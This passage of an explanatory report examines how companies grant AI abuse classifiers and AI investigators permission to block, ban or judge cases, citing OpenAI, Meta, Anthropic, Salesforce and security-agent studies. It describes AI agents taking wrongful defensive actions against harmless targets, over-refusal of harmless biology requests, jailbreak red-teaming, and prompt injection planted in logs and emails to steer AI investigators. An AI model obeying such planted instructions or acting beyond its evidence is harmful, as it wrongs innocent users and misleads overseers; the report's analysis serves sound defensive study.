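Next, the classifier can recommend cases to reviewers, who make the decision. Its flags now have to be worth a reviewer's time, which means a precision above 2.5% at the costs used earlier. The company should withdraw this permission if precision drops below that level or if the queue grows faster than reviewers can read it.

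The classifier can then take reversible actions, such as blocking a reply, provided that its false-positive rate is low in every language and user group affected, users can recover quickly from a mistake, and the company continues sampling. The same action can be easier to reverse in one product than in another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for AI agents exceeding their instructions. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when another company's software is using the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. A false alarm does more harm there, so the monitor should need stronger evidence to act.

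Permission to take irreversible actions without review should come last. Even if a company overturns a ban, it can't give back the weeks that someone spent without an account. Before allowing automatic bans, it should have careful reviewers check a sample of the accounts that the classifier would have banned, separately for each type of abuse. By the rule of three, 300 such accounts without a mistake would show that the rate of wrongful bans is probably below 1%. At the scale of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in half a year, 1% would still be 114,000 people. A single wrongful ban can also justify suspending permission if its cause, such as a misread medical term, could affect many others.

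Good results at one stage don't guarantee good results at the next. Blocking a reply shows an attacker what the classifier detects, so recall will probably fall once the classifier begins to act. Moving from blocking replies to banning users also requires a judgement about a person, not only about a reply.

### A classifier that may block but not ban

The two-stage system from the example of 10 million conversations a day raises about 5,900 flags, of which 15% are correct. With the same costs as before (1 for a review or a wrongful block, 10 for a wrongful ban and 40 for a miss), doing nothing costs an average of 6 per flag. Blocking without review costs 0.85, banning without review costs 8.5, and review costs 1. The company should therefore let the system block replies but have a person decide on any ban. It could write down the permissions like this:

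| Action | Permission | Evidence | When to withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score silently | Yes | Good test results and a limit on how long records are kept | Nobody is checking a sample of flags |
| Recommend a case for review | Yes | 60 of 400 sampled flags were correct | Fewer than 10 of 400 are correct |
| Block a reply | Yes, in languages with measured results | About 0.05% of legitimate conversations are blocked, and users can rephrase | Fewer than 40 of 400 are correct, or blocks exceed 0.1% of legitimate conversations in any language |
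| Ban an account | No | Would need 300 reviewed accounts without a mistake, for each type of abuse | Not yet granted |

The minimum of 40 correct flags in 400 is stricter than the costs require, since blocking would cost less than doing nothing until false flags rose about sevenfold, to some 35,000 a day. But a company should investigate before then. If precision is still 15%, a sample of 400 will almost never contain fewer than 40 correct flags.

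Some changes should trigger a new evaluation before the numbers move:

- **A new model.** Some classifiers read the chatbot's internal activity, which differs between models. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one. The classifier for a new model should run silently first, or start with recommendations.
- **A new policy.** The old labels may now be wrong, so reviewers have to relabel the test cases before anyone can calculate an error rate.
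- **A new language.** The classifier should only make recommendations in that language until reviewers who speak it have checked a sample.
- **A new attack.** This lowers recall but leaves the number of false alarms unchanged. The company should add protection, for instance by restricting a feature, and let the classifier go on blocking the attacks that it still recognises.

Retraining a classifier to catch a new attack can also make it block similar legitimate requests. The company in the safety case updates its classifiers every 24 hours, which leaves no time for weeks of silent running. It could instead test each update on a stored set of legitimate conversations and reject any version that blocks noticeably more of them than the current one.

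### OpenAI's decisions for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI accepted more false alarms in return for stronger protection when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Missed abuse could therefore do more harm, which lowers the threshold for acting under the cost rule.

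OpenAI's stricter setting for higher-risk accounts refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence, including many that the standard policy allows. OpenAI also gave its monitors more context on these users. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give vetted defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, it expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". They could interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

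The system card contains some evidence of the trade-off:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Harmful biology requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

The biology results come from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit. Protection improved on this test, but the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI ran the cyber test itself, on the model without its classifiers. The result probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI generated the prompts to defeat earlier models.

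The classifiers seem to have changed less. OpenAI tested its misuse monitor on a mixture of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators and synthetic examples. In offline tests, it found that the safety reasoner performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5, an earlier and less capable model. This suggests the case for releasing Astra rests more on better refusals and restricted access than on a more accurate monitor. Results on such a difficult mixture also can't show how many ordinary users the monitor would wrongly block.

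Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Part of this automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will always exist and tries to make finding them slow and costly, much as in the safety case. The amount of computing it used shows how hard it searched, but to estimate risk it would also need to know how long an attacker would take and how many attackers would persist.

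Treating higher-risk accounts this way is a sensible middle step, since a wrongly suspected user keeps the account. However, that user may notice only that the model refuses a lot and never learn that a label is the cause. People rarely appeal a decision they don't know about, so OpenAI would have to review a sample of these accounts to find its mistakes.

Vetting reduces the share of attackers in a group, which justifies blocking its members less readily. OpenAI explains in its post on trusted access for GPT-5.5 that its safeguards still stop approved defenders from using the model for activities such as stealing passwords. Because someone could steal a vetted account, individual members must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue.

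### Meta's conditions for replacing reviewers

Meta faces a different decision because its AI systems would take over work that people already do. In March 2026, it announced that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) allows an AI system to take the lead only after it has consistently performed better than Meta's existing systems in all of the company's tests, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers. People will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on informing the police when the law requires it.

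This standard is relative, so a system can meet it and still make many mistakes. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that, in Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations. If reviewers were wrong in 10% of cases, the models would still be wrong in 8.7%. A company also needs an absolute limit on errors for an action as serious as disabling an account.

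Meta reports early results in which one system caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. The number of people wrongly affected may fall by much less, because the system also removes more content. Suppose people had made 100 removals, 10 of them wrong, and the new system doubled the correct removals from 90 to 180 with a mistake rate of 4%. It would make seven or eight wrongful removals, only about a quarter fewer than before.

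Meta considers AI well suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics, according to a statement in San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*. Software may adapt to new tactics faster than thousands of reviewers can be retrained, but test results also go out of date fastest where tactics change quickly.

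The new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while earlier ones covered about 80 languages, but coverage doesn't establish accuracy.

According to heise, language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company wants them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. Some employees reportedly think that the rollout is too fast, that the models hide harmless posts and that Meta lacks adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects this criticism and denies that the rollout's main purpose is to help pay for its investment in AI.

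Losing reviewers makes it harder to withdraw a model's permission to act without review. If the model starts failing, Meta can hand the work back to people only if enough trained reviewers are still available. It also needs people to label the samples that would reveal the failure. Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, and it will need new decisions of that kind as its rules and users change.

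### Should companies judge their own evidence?

OpenAI and Meta each decide whether their own evidence is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safeguards Report goes to a Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. The system card is a public summary of that report.

People who favour outside testing point to a conflict of interest, because the company that wants to release a model also chooses the test cases, the definition of a successful attack and the acceptable level of risk. Even an honest team can make choices that favour a pending launch. Outsiders often can't check the result. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a recall of 93.5% on important prompts that testers wrote while attempting tasks related to new biological threats. It withholds the underlying scenarios, so a reader can't judge how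 well the prompts cover the danger.

Secrecy also affects companies that buy classifiers. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that engineers choosing a tool to detect child sexual abuse material usually can't find out how often it misses AI-generated images, or whether it works equally well across skin tones. They then set thresholds wrongly and send reviewers to the wrong cases. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for its own classifier of such images, the kind of document the article calls for.

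Companies reply that full disclosure would help attackers by showing them what a classifier misses, and that describing a biological threat scenario could itself be harmful. Live traffic also contains private conversations that users never agreed to show to an outside auditor.

The secrecy argument is a good reason not to publish everything, but it doesn't rule out confidential testing. OpenAI already shares its threat scenarios with selected outsiders and gives red-teaming firms more access than ordinary users have. Red-teaming also doesn't require access to users' private conversations, because testers write their own requests.

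Privacy is a stronger objection when the question is how many legitimate users a classifier blocks, because somebody has to read real conversations to find out. Even so, an auditor could work inside the company's secure systems, choose a random sample of conversations with names removed, and check how staff had labelled them. This would still expose some private material to another person. But the company's own reviewers already read such material when they measure precision, so the added intrusion could be small if the sample were small.

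Outside testers may have only a few weeks to test a system and know less about it than the people who built it. If the developer picks and pays them, they also have a reason to avoid upsetting it. They also couldn't approve every daily update to a classifier. A workable division would leave daily changes to the developer and have testers chosen by someone else check the evidence before a classifier gains a new power, such as banning accounts without review.

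## AI investigators that judge accounts and cases

An AI investigator collects more evidence than a classifier that scores one message. It can connect messages that a user sent weeks apart, and it can query logs, payment records and other detection tools, using each result to choose the next search. It can compare an innocent explanation with a guilty one. It can also write up the case, which Kath and colleagues see as a way to help reviewers with long threads and complicated policies.

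AI investigators are appealing partly because they cost little. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDA, an experimental investigator that cost about 11 cents and took about 13 seconds per alert. At that price, investigating all 100,940 daily flags from the one-stage classifier in the 10-million example would cost about $11,000, while human reviewers would need 8,400 hours. An AI investigator could therefore check flags that aren't worth a person's time, provided its verdicts are reliable. Most of the tests so far come from computer security, where investigators judge alerts about logins and network traffic.

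### One case from alert to verdict

Suppose a security tester with a valid contract asks a chatbot for help breaking into a payroll server. A classifier flags him, and an AI investigator reviews the case.

The investigator searches his past conversations for signs of permission and finds none, because the contract is in his work email. The empty result shows only that one search failed, but the investigator may treat it as evidence that he is lying. Tsegai and colleagues measured the opposite mistake, in which agents took empty results as a reason to close a case. One common type of agent dismissed 98.6% of real attacks when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.

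Next, the investigator queries a tool that rates internet addresses. The tool reports that his address belongs to criminals, because he shares a VPN with some. The investigator can't see how the tool reached that answer, so it has to decide how much to trust it.

It then reads his messages. He asked how to extract passwords from a test copy of the server, but the investigator records that he wanted passwords from the live server. Language models can misread a fact like this or invent one.

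Suspects write much of the evidence in an abuse case, so a real thief could add a line telling any automated reviewer that the company has already approved his work. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) planted instructions in the emails and logs that security agents had to read. Crude commands to ignore the rules rarely worked. Instructions written to fit the situation worked more often, and in 15% to 25% of episodes, depending on the model, the agent took an action using a detail that appeared only in the planted text.

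Finally, the investigator writes that the user "repeatedly sought access to payroll data without authorisation" and gives a confidence of 95%. The only support for "without authorisation" is the failed search, which is not in the summary, and a busy reviewer may accept the sentence as it stands.

Small error rates add up over a case like this. If each of the five steps had a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, about 23% of cases would contain at least one error.

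### Having another model challenge the verdict

An obvious remedy is to make the AI investigator check its own work. Tsegai and colleagues tested this on 1,247 alerts from a simulation of an attack on a company's network. The attack caused 225 of them. Each investigator started with one alert, searched the logs for evidence, and either dismissed the alert or escalated it to a person. The researchers compared five common ways of organising the investigator, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

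Every design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The simplest one, which made up to three searches and then decided, did best overall. In the two designs that had the model review its own verdict, the reviews corrected 41 mistakes and introduced 211 new ones. The model often reinterpreted the same evidence instead of finding more.

AIDA separates these jobs among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The third decides or requests more evidence. It may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of an innocent explanation or the search was thorough enough.

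One alert concerned a successful email login. The first agent found seven logins to the same account within three minutes and proposed, with 95% confidence, that this was an attack. The second pointed out that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The third agent correctly closed the alert. It overturned 31 verdicts in the whole test and was right each time.

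AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 1.2% of the harmless ones. The debate between agents may explain little of the improvement. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack.

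The test was also easier than it looks. Two types of web-server error produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line rule that escalated those two types would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. AIDA caught only one of the five alerts from the rarer stages of the attack. It did catch 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second simulation with a wider range of attacks, so the design is promising, but the sample is small.

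### When the investigator's tools are wrong

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026), a study from Northeastern University, measured how small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, respond to faulty evidence. Each case was a network flow, a record of traffic between two computers. The model had to label the flow as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack, or abstain and pass it to a person. It saw only the labels and confidence scores from four detectors and a note on how each one worked, not the traffic itself. Two detectors were almost perfect, one was right 99.3% of the time, and one, which could only report "harmless" or "anomalous", was right 81% of the time.

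Zhang then corrupted one, two or three of the detectors so that they gave the same wrong answer. They labelled an attack as harmless, and a harmless flow as a randomly chosen attack. Each detector reported false answers with the confidence it normally reports when it is right, so the scores did not reveal which answers were false.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts, counting abstentions as errors. Ranges cover two versions of the test, one in which the same detectors stayed corrupted and one in which the corrupted detectors changed from flow to flow.

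| Investigator | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, unverified | 1.00 | 0.64–0.72 | 0.29–0.34 | 0.07–0.08 |
| Llama 8B, unverified | 0.97 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.16–0.21 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 7B with independent check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Llama 8B with independent check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.84 |
| Fixed rule with independent check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80–0.83 |
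| Independent check alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When one detector was corrupted, asking the unverified models to reason step by step raised Llama's accuracy substantially, to 0.86–0.88. With three corrupted, neither model's accuracy exceeded 0.13.

The low scores reflect two different failures. With one corrupted detector, the models in the table's first two rows adopted the false label in at most 2% of cases and mostly abstained. In abuse detection, so many abstentions would overload reviewers, but few innocent people would be banned. With three corrupted detectors, the same models gave the false label in 39% to 52% of cases, which could mean wrongful bans as well as missed abuse.

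The models also abstained when no evidence was corrupted. On 300 flows where uncorrupted detectors disagreed, Llama abstained 63% of the time and was right only 37% of the time. Statistical rules that took each detector's track record into account were at least 99% accurate on the same flows. The models' written reasons suggest that they mostly counted the detectors' verdicts. When they abstained on corrupted evidence, 94% of their explanations cited conflict between the detectors, even when three of the four agreed.

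A single detector's confidence could cause an abstention. Qwen 7B abstained on 1% of flows when one corrupted detector reported a confidence of 0.5, and on 13% when that detector reported 0.99. Even at 0.99, the model rarely adopted the wrong label.

### The independent check and its own errors

Zhang's remedy was to compare each flow's raw measurements with up to 20,000 labelled examples of each type of traffic. The check calculates a ratio for each label that the detectors propose:

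trust score = distance to the nearest example of any other type / distance to the nearest example of the proposed type

If a flow is 2 units from the nearest example of a port scan and 6 from the nearest example of anything else, the score for "port scan" is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Any score above 1 supports the label. Corrupted detectors can't change this score, because the check doesn't use their outputs.

The system first takes a vote among the detectors, ignoring their confidence. It calls the language model only if more than one detector differs from the majority or the check's result differs from the vote, which happened on less than 1% of clean traffic. The model then receives the check's result in plain words. With three corrupted detectors, this method restored accuracy to between 0.84 and 0.88.

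But the check alone was right on every flow in the main test, so adding a language model could only make its answers worse. Part of the problem was that the models misread the check. In an earlier version of the system, they adopted the false label 307 times. The check had pointed to the correct label every time, yet 88% of the written explanations cited it as support for the wrong one. Stating the result as "supports" or "does not support" nearly eliminated these errors. Zhang treats this as a hypothesis, because failures on the test data had prompted the new wording.

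Zhang then mislabelled 5% to 30% of the check's reference examples, which reduced the check's accuracy to between 90% and 59%. Even though no detectors were corrupted, the investigators' accuracy fell about as far, because they accepted the check's wrong results over those of four correct tools.

Counting the check as a fifth vote worked much better in that situation. Accuracy stayed at 98% or above with no more than one corrupted detector. With three corrupted, the false votes were the majority and accuracy fell to between 7% and 27%, while the models that used the check to test the detectors' answers reached 52% to 81%. The best way to use a noisy check therefore depends on how many detectors are corrupted, which a company usually doesn't know. The company can at least measure the check's accuracy on labelled cases and prevent the people who run the detectors from editing the check's reference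 data.

### Larger models and conversations

Zhang tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, compressed to run locally. A frontier model may be better at working out which tool is wrong, but a larger model did not help in Zhang's study, where Qwen 14B abstained more often than Qwen 7B at every level of false confidence. Size also did not reliably predict performance in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, where a newer Qwen model with 9 billion parameters ran AIDA as well as GPT-4.1 and better than open-weight models with 70 and 120 billion.

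An AI investigator could be more or less reliable when judging conversations than when judging network flows. In Zhang's test, the model knew almost nothing about a flow except what the detectors reported. An investigator that reads a conversation can notice that a tool has labelled a cake recipe as malware. But it can also obey instructions hidden in the conversation, and Zhang's data contained no such instructions.

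A good independent check is also harder to build for conversations. Comparing a flow with known examples works because different attacks produce different measurements. But a thief and a security tester can send the same words, so comparing texts would group them together. A useful check on the payroll man would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as confirmation from the company that hired him.

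The traffic came from a laboratory in 2017. The test used equal numbers of all six types, and no attacker adapted to the check, so the exact accuracy figures are unlikely to apply elsewhere. The warning about shared errors probably applies more widely, since any investigator that relies on other tools can inherit their mistakes.

### Tests of stronger investigators

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more capable models can follow a trail of evidence. The team, mostly at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected its logs in 57 database tables. An agent starts with an alert and a few related details, then has up to 25 steps to find a particular fact, such as the identifier of a compromised account. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains an intermediate clue.

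Microsoft (2025) reported in October that GPT-5 led with an average of 56.2%. The latest version of the paper, from 2026, gives 60.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may do better. GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 29.3%, so progress has been fast. However, the benchmark measures whether an agent can find facts about an attack that did happen. It includes no innocent suspects, so a high score wouldn't show that an agent can clear one.

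Verdicts can look much more accurate when someone has already selected the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly on one set and 34 of 35 on another. According to Tsegai and colleagues, this benchmark supplies a file of relevant network traffic with each alert, while their own agents had to find the evidence. The models also differ, so the gap in results can't be attributed to searching alone. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts in the two sets, but with so few alerts, its true false-positive rate could be nearly 4% by the rule of three.

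Agents that can act face a further problem. Barnes gave four frontier models control of a simulated company's defences during an attack, with the power to isolate computers, block websites and reset accounts. All four identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often acted against harmless targets too:

| Model | Episodes in which it acted | Episodes with at least one wrong action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target |
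|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

Barnes calls the third column a false-positive rate, but it counts episodes, not harmless targets, so it can't be compared with false-positive rates for classifiers. Each model played only 40 episodes, and the instructions listed every defensive tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Even so, an investigator can be right about the main suspect and still do harm, for example by correctly banning a fraudster but also closing three innocent accounts that share his internet address.

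### What Anthropic's and Salesforce's figures leave out

Anthropic has developed a score for accounts that use AI in cyberattacks, called the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, explain that it has three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's intent is, their technical skill and their attempts to avoid detection.
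- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how much the model could help with the requested harm. Tools that can automate actions, such as the coding agent Claude Code, score highest.
- Impact, up to 30 points, combines the safety classifiers' scores with investigators' assessments of actual or possible damage.

Claude grades a user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Leaving that grade out of the ARiES score hardly changes the ranking of accounts, so the score doesn't depend much on it. But the classifiers' scores also feed into the ARiES score, so a high ARiES score doesn't independently confirm what the classifiers found.

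The analysis covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had already banned and knew enough about to study. The sample includes no legitimate security testers, so it can't show how many of them would get a high score. It also includes no abusers whom Anthropic missed.

Only 54 of the 832 banned accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, which is spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Lateral movement could be rare among attackers, or Anthropic could be bad at detecting it. Suppose 1,000 accounts wrote malware and another 1,000 did lateral movement, and Anthropic caught 80% of the first group but only 5% of the second. Lateral movement would then make up 6% of the banned accounts but half of the actual abuse. Anthropic is using the study to extend its classifiers, which should help it catch more accounts like the ones it has already banned.

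Salesforce, which sells business software, looks for abuse of the AI agents that its customers build. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes a system that reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading them, because the prompts are customers' private data. According to unofficial notes on the talk of the same title (2026), the system records what each agent does, such as how often it queries a database and whether it opens sensitive fields it has never used before. The system compares this behaviour with what is normal for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. A language model then explains each alert in plain English. The team chose a simple detection method partly so that these explanations would be accurate.

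One alert per 60,000 prompts is a manageable workload, but that rate doesn't measure accuracy. If all 30 alerts were correct, recall would be 100% if there were 30 cases of abuse that day, but only 1% if there were 3,000. The notes give no recall figure. According to the notes, the team tuned the system towards a desired number of alerts, so the low total partly reflects that choice. An agent built for abuse might also look normal, because the system would learn the agent's baseline from abusive sessions.

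Salesforce still treats the system as a pilot, and alerts take 12 to 24 hours to appear. The company plans to let the software shut down sessions automatically only after a red team has tested it.

### What to test separately

A single accuracy figure can't show why an investigator fails, so a company should separately test faithfulness to evidence, verdict accuracy, abstention and independence.

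Faithfulness means that every claim in the write-up matches a record. Reviewers can take a random sample of claims, open the records behind them, and count the claims whose record is missing or was misread. They should include cases with correct verdicts, since an investigator can reach the right answer from a false fact. The company can also change one piece of evidence and run the case again. If the payroll man's valid contract is added to the file and the investigator still writes that he had no authorisation, it isn't using the evidence.

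To measure verdict accuracy, a company needs both innocent and guilty cases in realistic proportions. About 18% of the alerts in AIDA's main test came from the attack, and 95% of its escalations were correct. If only one case in 10,000 were abusive and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of its escalations would be correct. The company should also count each wrong action separately, so that one correct ban doesn't hide three wrongful ones.

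Abstention is harder to score, because the right amount depends on the cost of a mistake. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) argues that leaving some cases uncertain is better than labelling an attack harmless. This is reasonable, but an investigator that abstained on everything would never be wrong. Suppose one investigator decides 95% of the 5,900 daily flags from the two-stage system and gets 3% of those wrong, while a more cautious one decides 60% and gets 0.5% wrong:

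| | Left for reviewers | Wrong verdicts | Cost if a mistake costs 10 | Cost if a mistake costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides 95% | 295 | 168 | about 2,000 | about 17,100 |
| Decides 60% | 2,360 | 18 | about 2,500 | about 4,100 |

The bolder investigator is slightly cheaper if a mistake costs 10 times as much as a review, but the cautious one is far cheaper if a mistake costs 100 times as much. A company should also check which cases the investigator leaves undecided. Most of Llama's abstentions in Zhang's study were unnecessary, because a fixed rule could have settled nearly all of those cases.

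The last property is independence from the classifier that raised the alert, which matters for any second stage. To test it, a company could take 200 accounts that careful reviewers have found legitimate and have the investigator judge each one twice, in separate sessions, once with a classifier's alert attached and once without. If the investigator judged 4 accounts abusive without the alert and 30 with it, the alert would be causing most of the errors in the second set.

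An investigator also can't find abuse in cases that never reach it. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) found that an AI auditor caught 81.5% of harmful agent runs when it checked every action, but 72.8% when a cheaper first stage chose which actions it checked.

A company could therefore also send its investigator a random sample of unflagged cases. In the 10-million example, showing that recall was at least 80% meant reading about 136,000 unflagged conversations, or more than 11,000 hours of work. At AIDA's price, an investigator could read them for about $15,000. At AIDA's error rate, it would also wrongly flag about 1,600 of them, which reviewers could clear in about 130 hours. But if the investigator missed the same kinds of abuse as the classifier, it would report a clean sample however much of that abuse the sample contained.

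## What human review adds and how it fails

A reviewer who opens the payroll man's case can ask him for his contract and phone the company that signed it. The AI investigator searched only his conversations, so it could not have found that evidence. But a reviewer with five minutes for each case will rarely make that call and may accept the investigator's summary. How much human review protects users therefore depends on what reviewers are allowed to do and how cases are presented to them.

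### What a person can contribute

A human reviewer can look at evidence outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. The studio advertised its service as fully human, and over two weeks in April 2026 these characters chatted with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing companion, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Anthropic's investigators had to examine the whole operation, including software that hid features from app-store reviewers.

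People can also judge what somebody meant. Meta uses reviewers when a post's sentiment is unclear, its language is particularly complex or its imagery depends heavily on context. A reviewer who knows the local slang may recognise that an apparent threat is a joke between friends.

Human reviewers can also notice when the rules don't cover a case. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI can only draw on the past, so moderation needs people to deliberate, hear appeals and interpret a community's values. This argument is more convincing for writing rules than for applying them. A language model can apply a written rule to a post unlike any it has seen, but someone has to decide what the rule should be.

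A person can be accountable for a decision by explaining it, answering questions about it and changing it. That accountability means little if the reviewer has no authority to overrule the software.

Many reviewers have little opportunity to do any of this. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, explains that platforms write black-and-white rules for frontline staff so that different reviewers reach the same decisions. Platforms largely don't allow these reviewers to use discretion. Escalation and policy teams can consider what the platform wants a rule to achieve, but they work slowly and see only a tiny fraction of cases. "Human review" can therefore mean review by a contractor who has to apply the rules as written or by an expert who may depart from them.

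Kath and colleagues describe a division of labour in which software decides easy cases quickly and sends hard ones to an expert, along with its reasons and the relevant policy clauses. This saves the expert time, but the expert never sees a hard case that the software misclassifies as easy.

### The biologists whose purpose Anthropic could not establish

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

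The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request. Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of subject and institution. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

Anthropic describes four other cases. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, but the classifiers had confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. Someone used another account to produce a grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so banning it would affect them too. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the researchers described largely medical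 aims.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on New York Times reporting, also stresses that the company doesn't know whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen.

Further review could have settled some questions of fact. A reviewer could ask the institution whether the project exists, ask the funder who is paying for it, and check whether a biosafety committee has approved it. But the reviewer first has to know who the user is, and these users hid behind resellers or automatically generated usernames. Some of the traffic also went through a service that kept no record of conversations, so reviewers could not read them. Asking an institution about a scientist could also put that scientist at risk, and Anthropic withheld names from its report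 for the same reason.

Even a complete file might not have revealed the purpose of the research. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work, so their honest answers about their intentions would have misled a reviewer.

Anthropic therefore had to decide without knowing the purpose. If a company considers a missed weapons project 10,000 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, it minimizes expected harm by refusing to help whenever the chance of misuse is above about 0.01%. That can justify withholding an answer from someone who is almost certainly innocent, but it does not justify treating that person as a weapons developer. Anthropic also shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities, which could harm an innocent scientist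 far more than a refusal would.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases because the users had evaded its regional restrictions, which reviewers could establish without knowing anyone's intentions. But that reason doesn't help them decide what to do about a scientist with the same project in a country that Anthropic serves.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical fields. It wants to offer the most advanced biology features only to approved users, based on evidence about their accounts and institutions. This would move much of the human review to the application stage, when a legitimate scientist has a reason to supply documents. Such checks would not necessarily exclude a program like Biopreparat, whose researchers could have supplied genuine documents from a real institute.

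### Why a good reviewer still confirms many false flags

Most abuse cases are clearer than these, but reviewers still make mistakes, and when abuse is rare, even a low error rate can make many of the bans wrong. In the example of 10 million conversations a day, the two-stage system sends reviewers 882 true flags and 5,000 false ones. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, and the company bans every user whose flag they confirm. The company then makes 794 correct bans and 250 wrongful ones, so 24% of the bans are wrong.

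This reviewer decides about 94% of the cases correctly, but false flags outnumber true ones by almost six to one. To keep wrongful bans below 1% of all bans, the reviewer could confirm at most 8 of the 5,000 false flags.

Suppose that the reviewer starts deferring to the software and confirms 20% of the false flags. The number of wrongful bans rises to 1,000, or 56% of all bans. Deference would probably lead the reviewer to confirm more of the true flags too, but even if the reviewer confirmed 97% of them, 54% of the bans would be wrong.

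Imperfect review can still be worthwhile. With the earlier weights (1 for a review, 10 for a wrongful ban and 40 for a miss), the total loss for a day is about 11,900 units with the careful reviewer, about 19,400 with the deferential reviewer and about 35,000 if all the flags are ignored.

A company can watch for deference by tracking the share of flags that reviewers confirm, which would rise from 18% to 31% in this example. But a better classifier would also raise that share, so the company would need to have some decisions checked again to find the cause.

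### What studies of other work suggest

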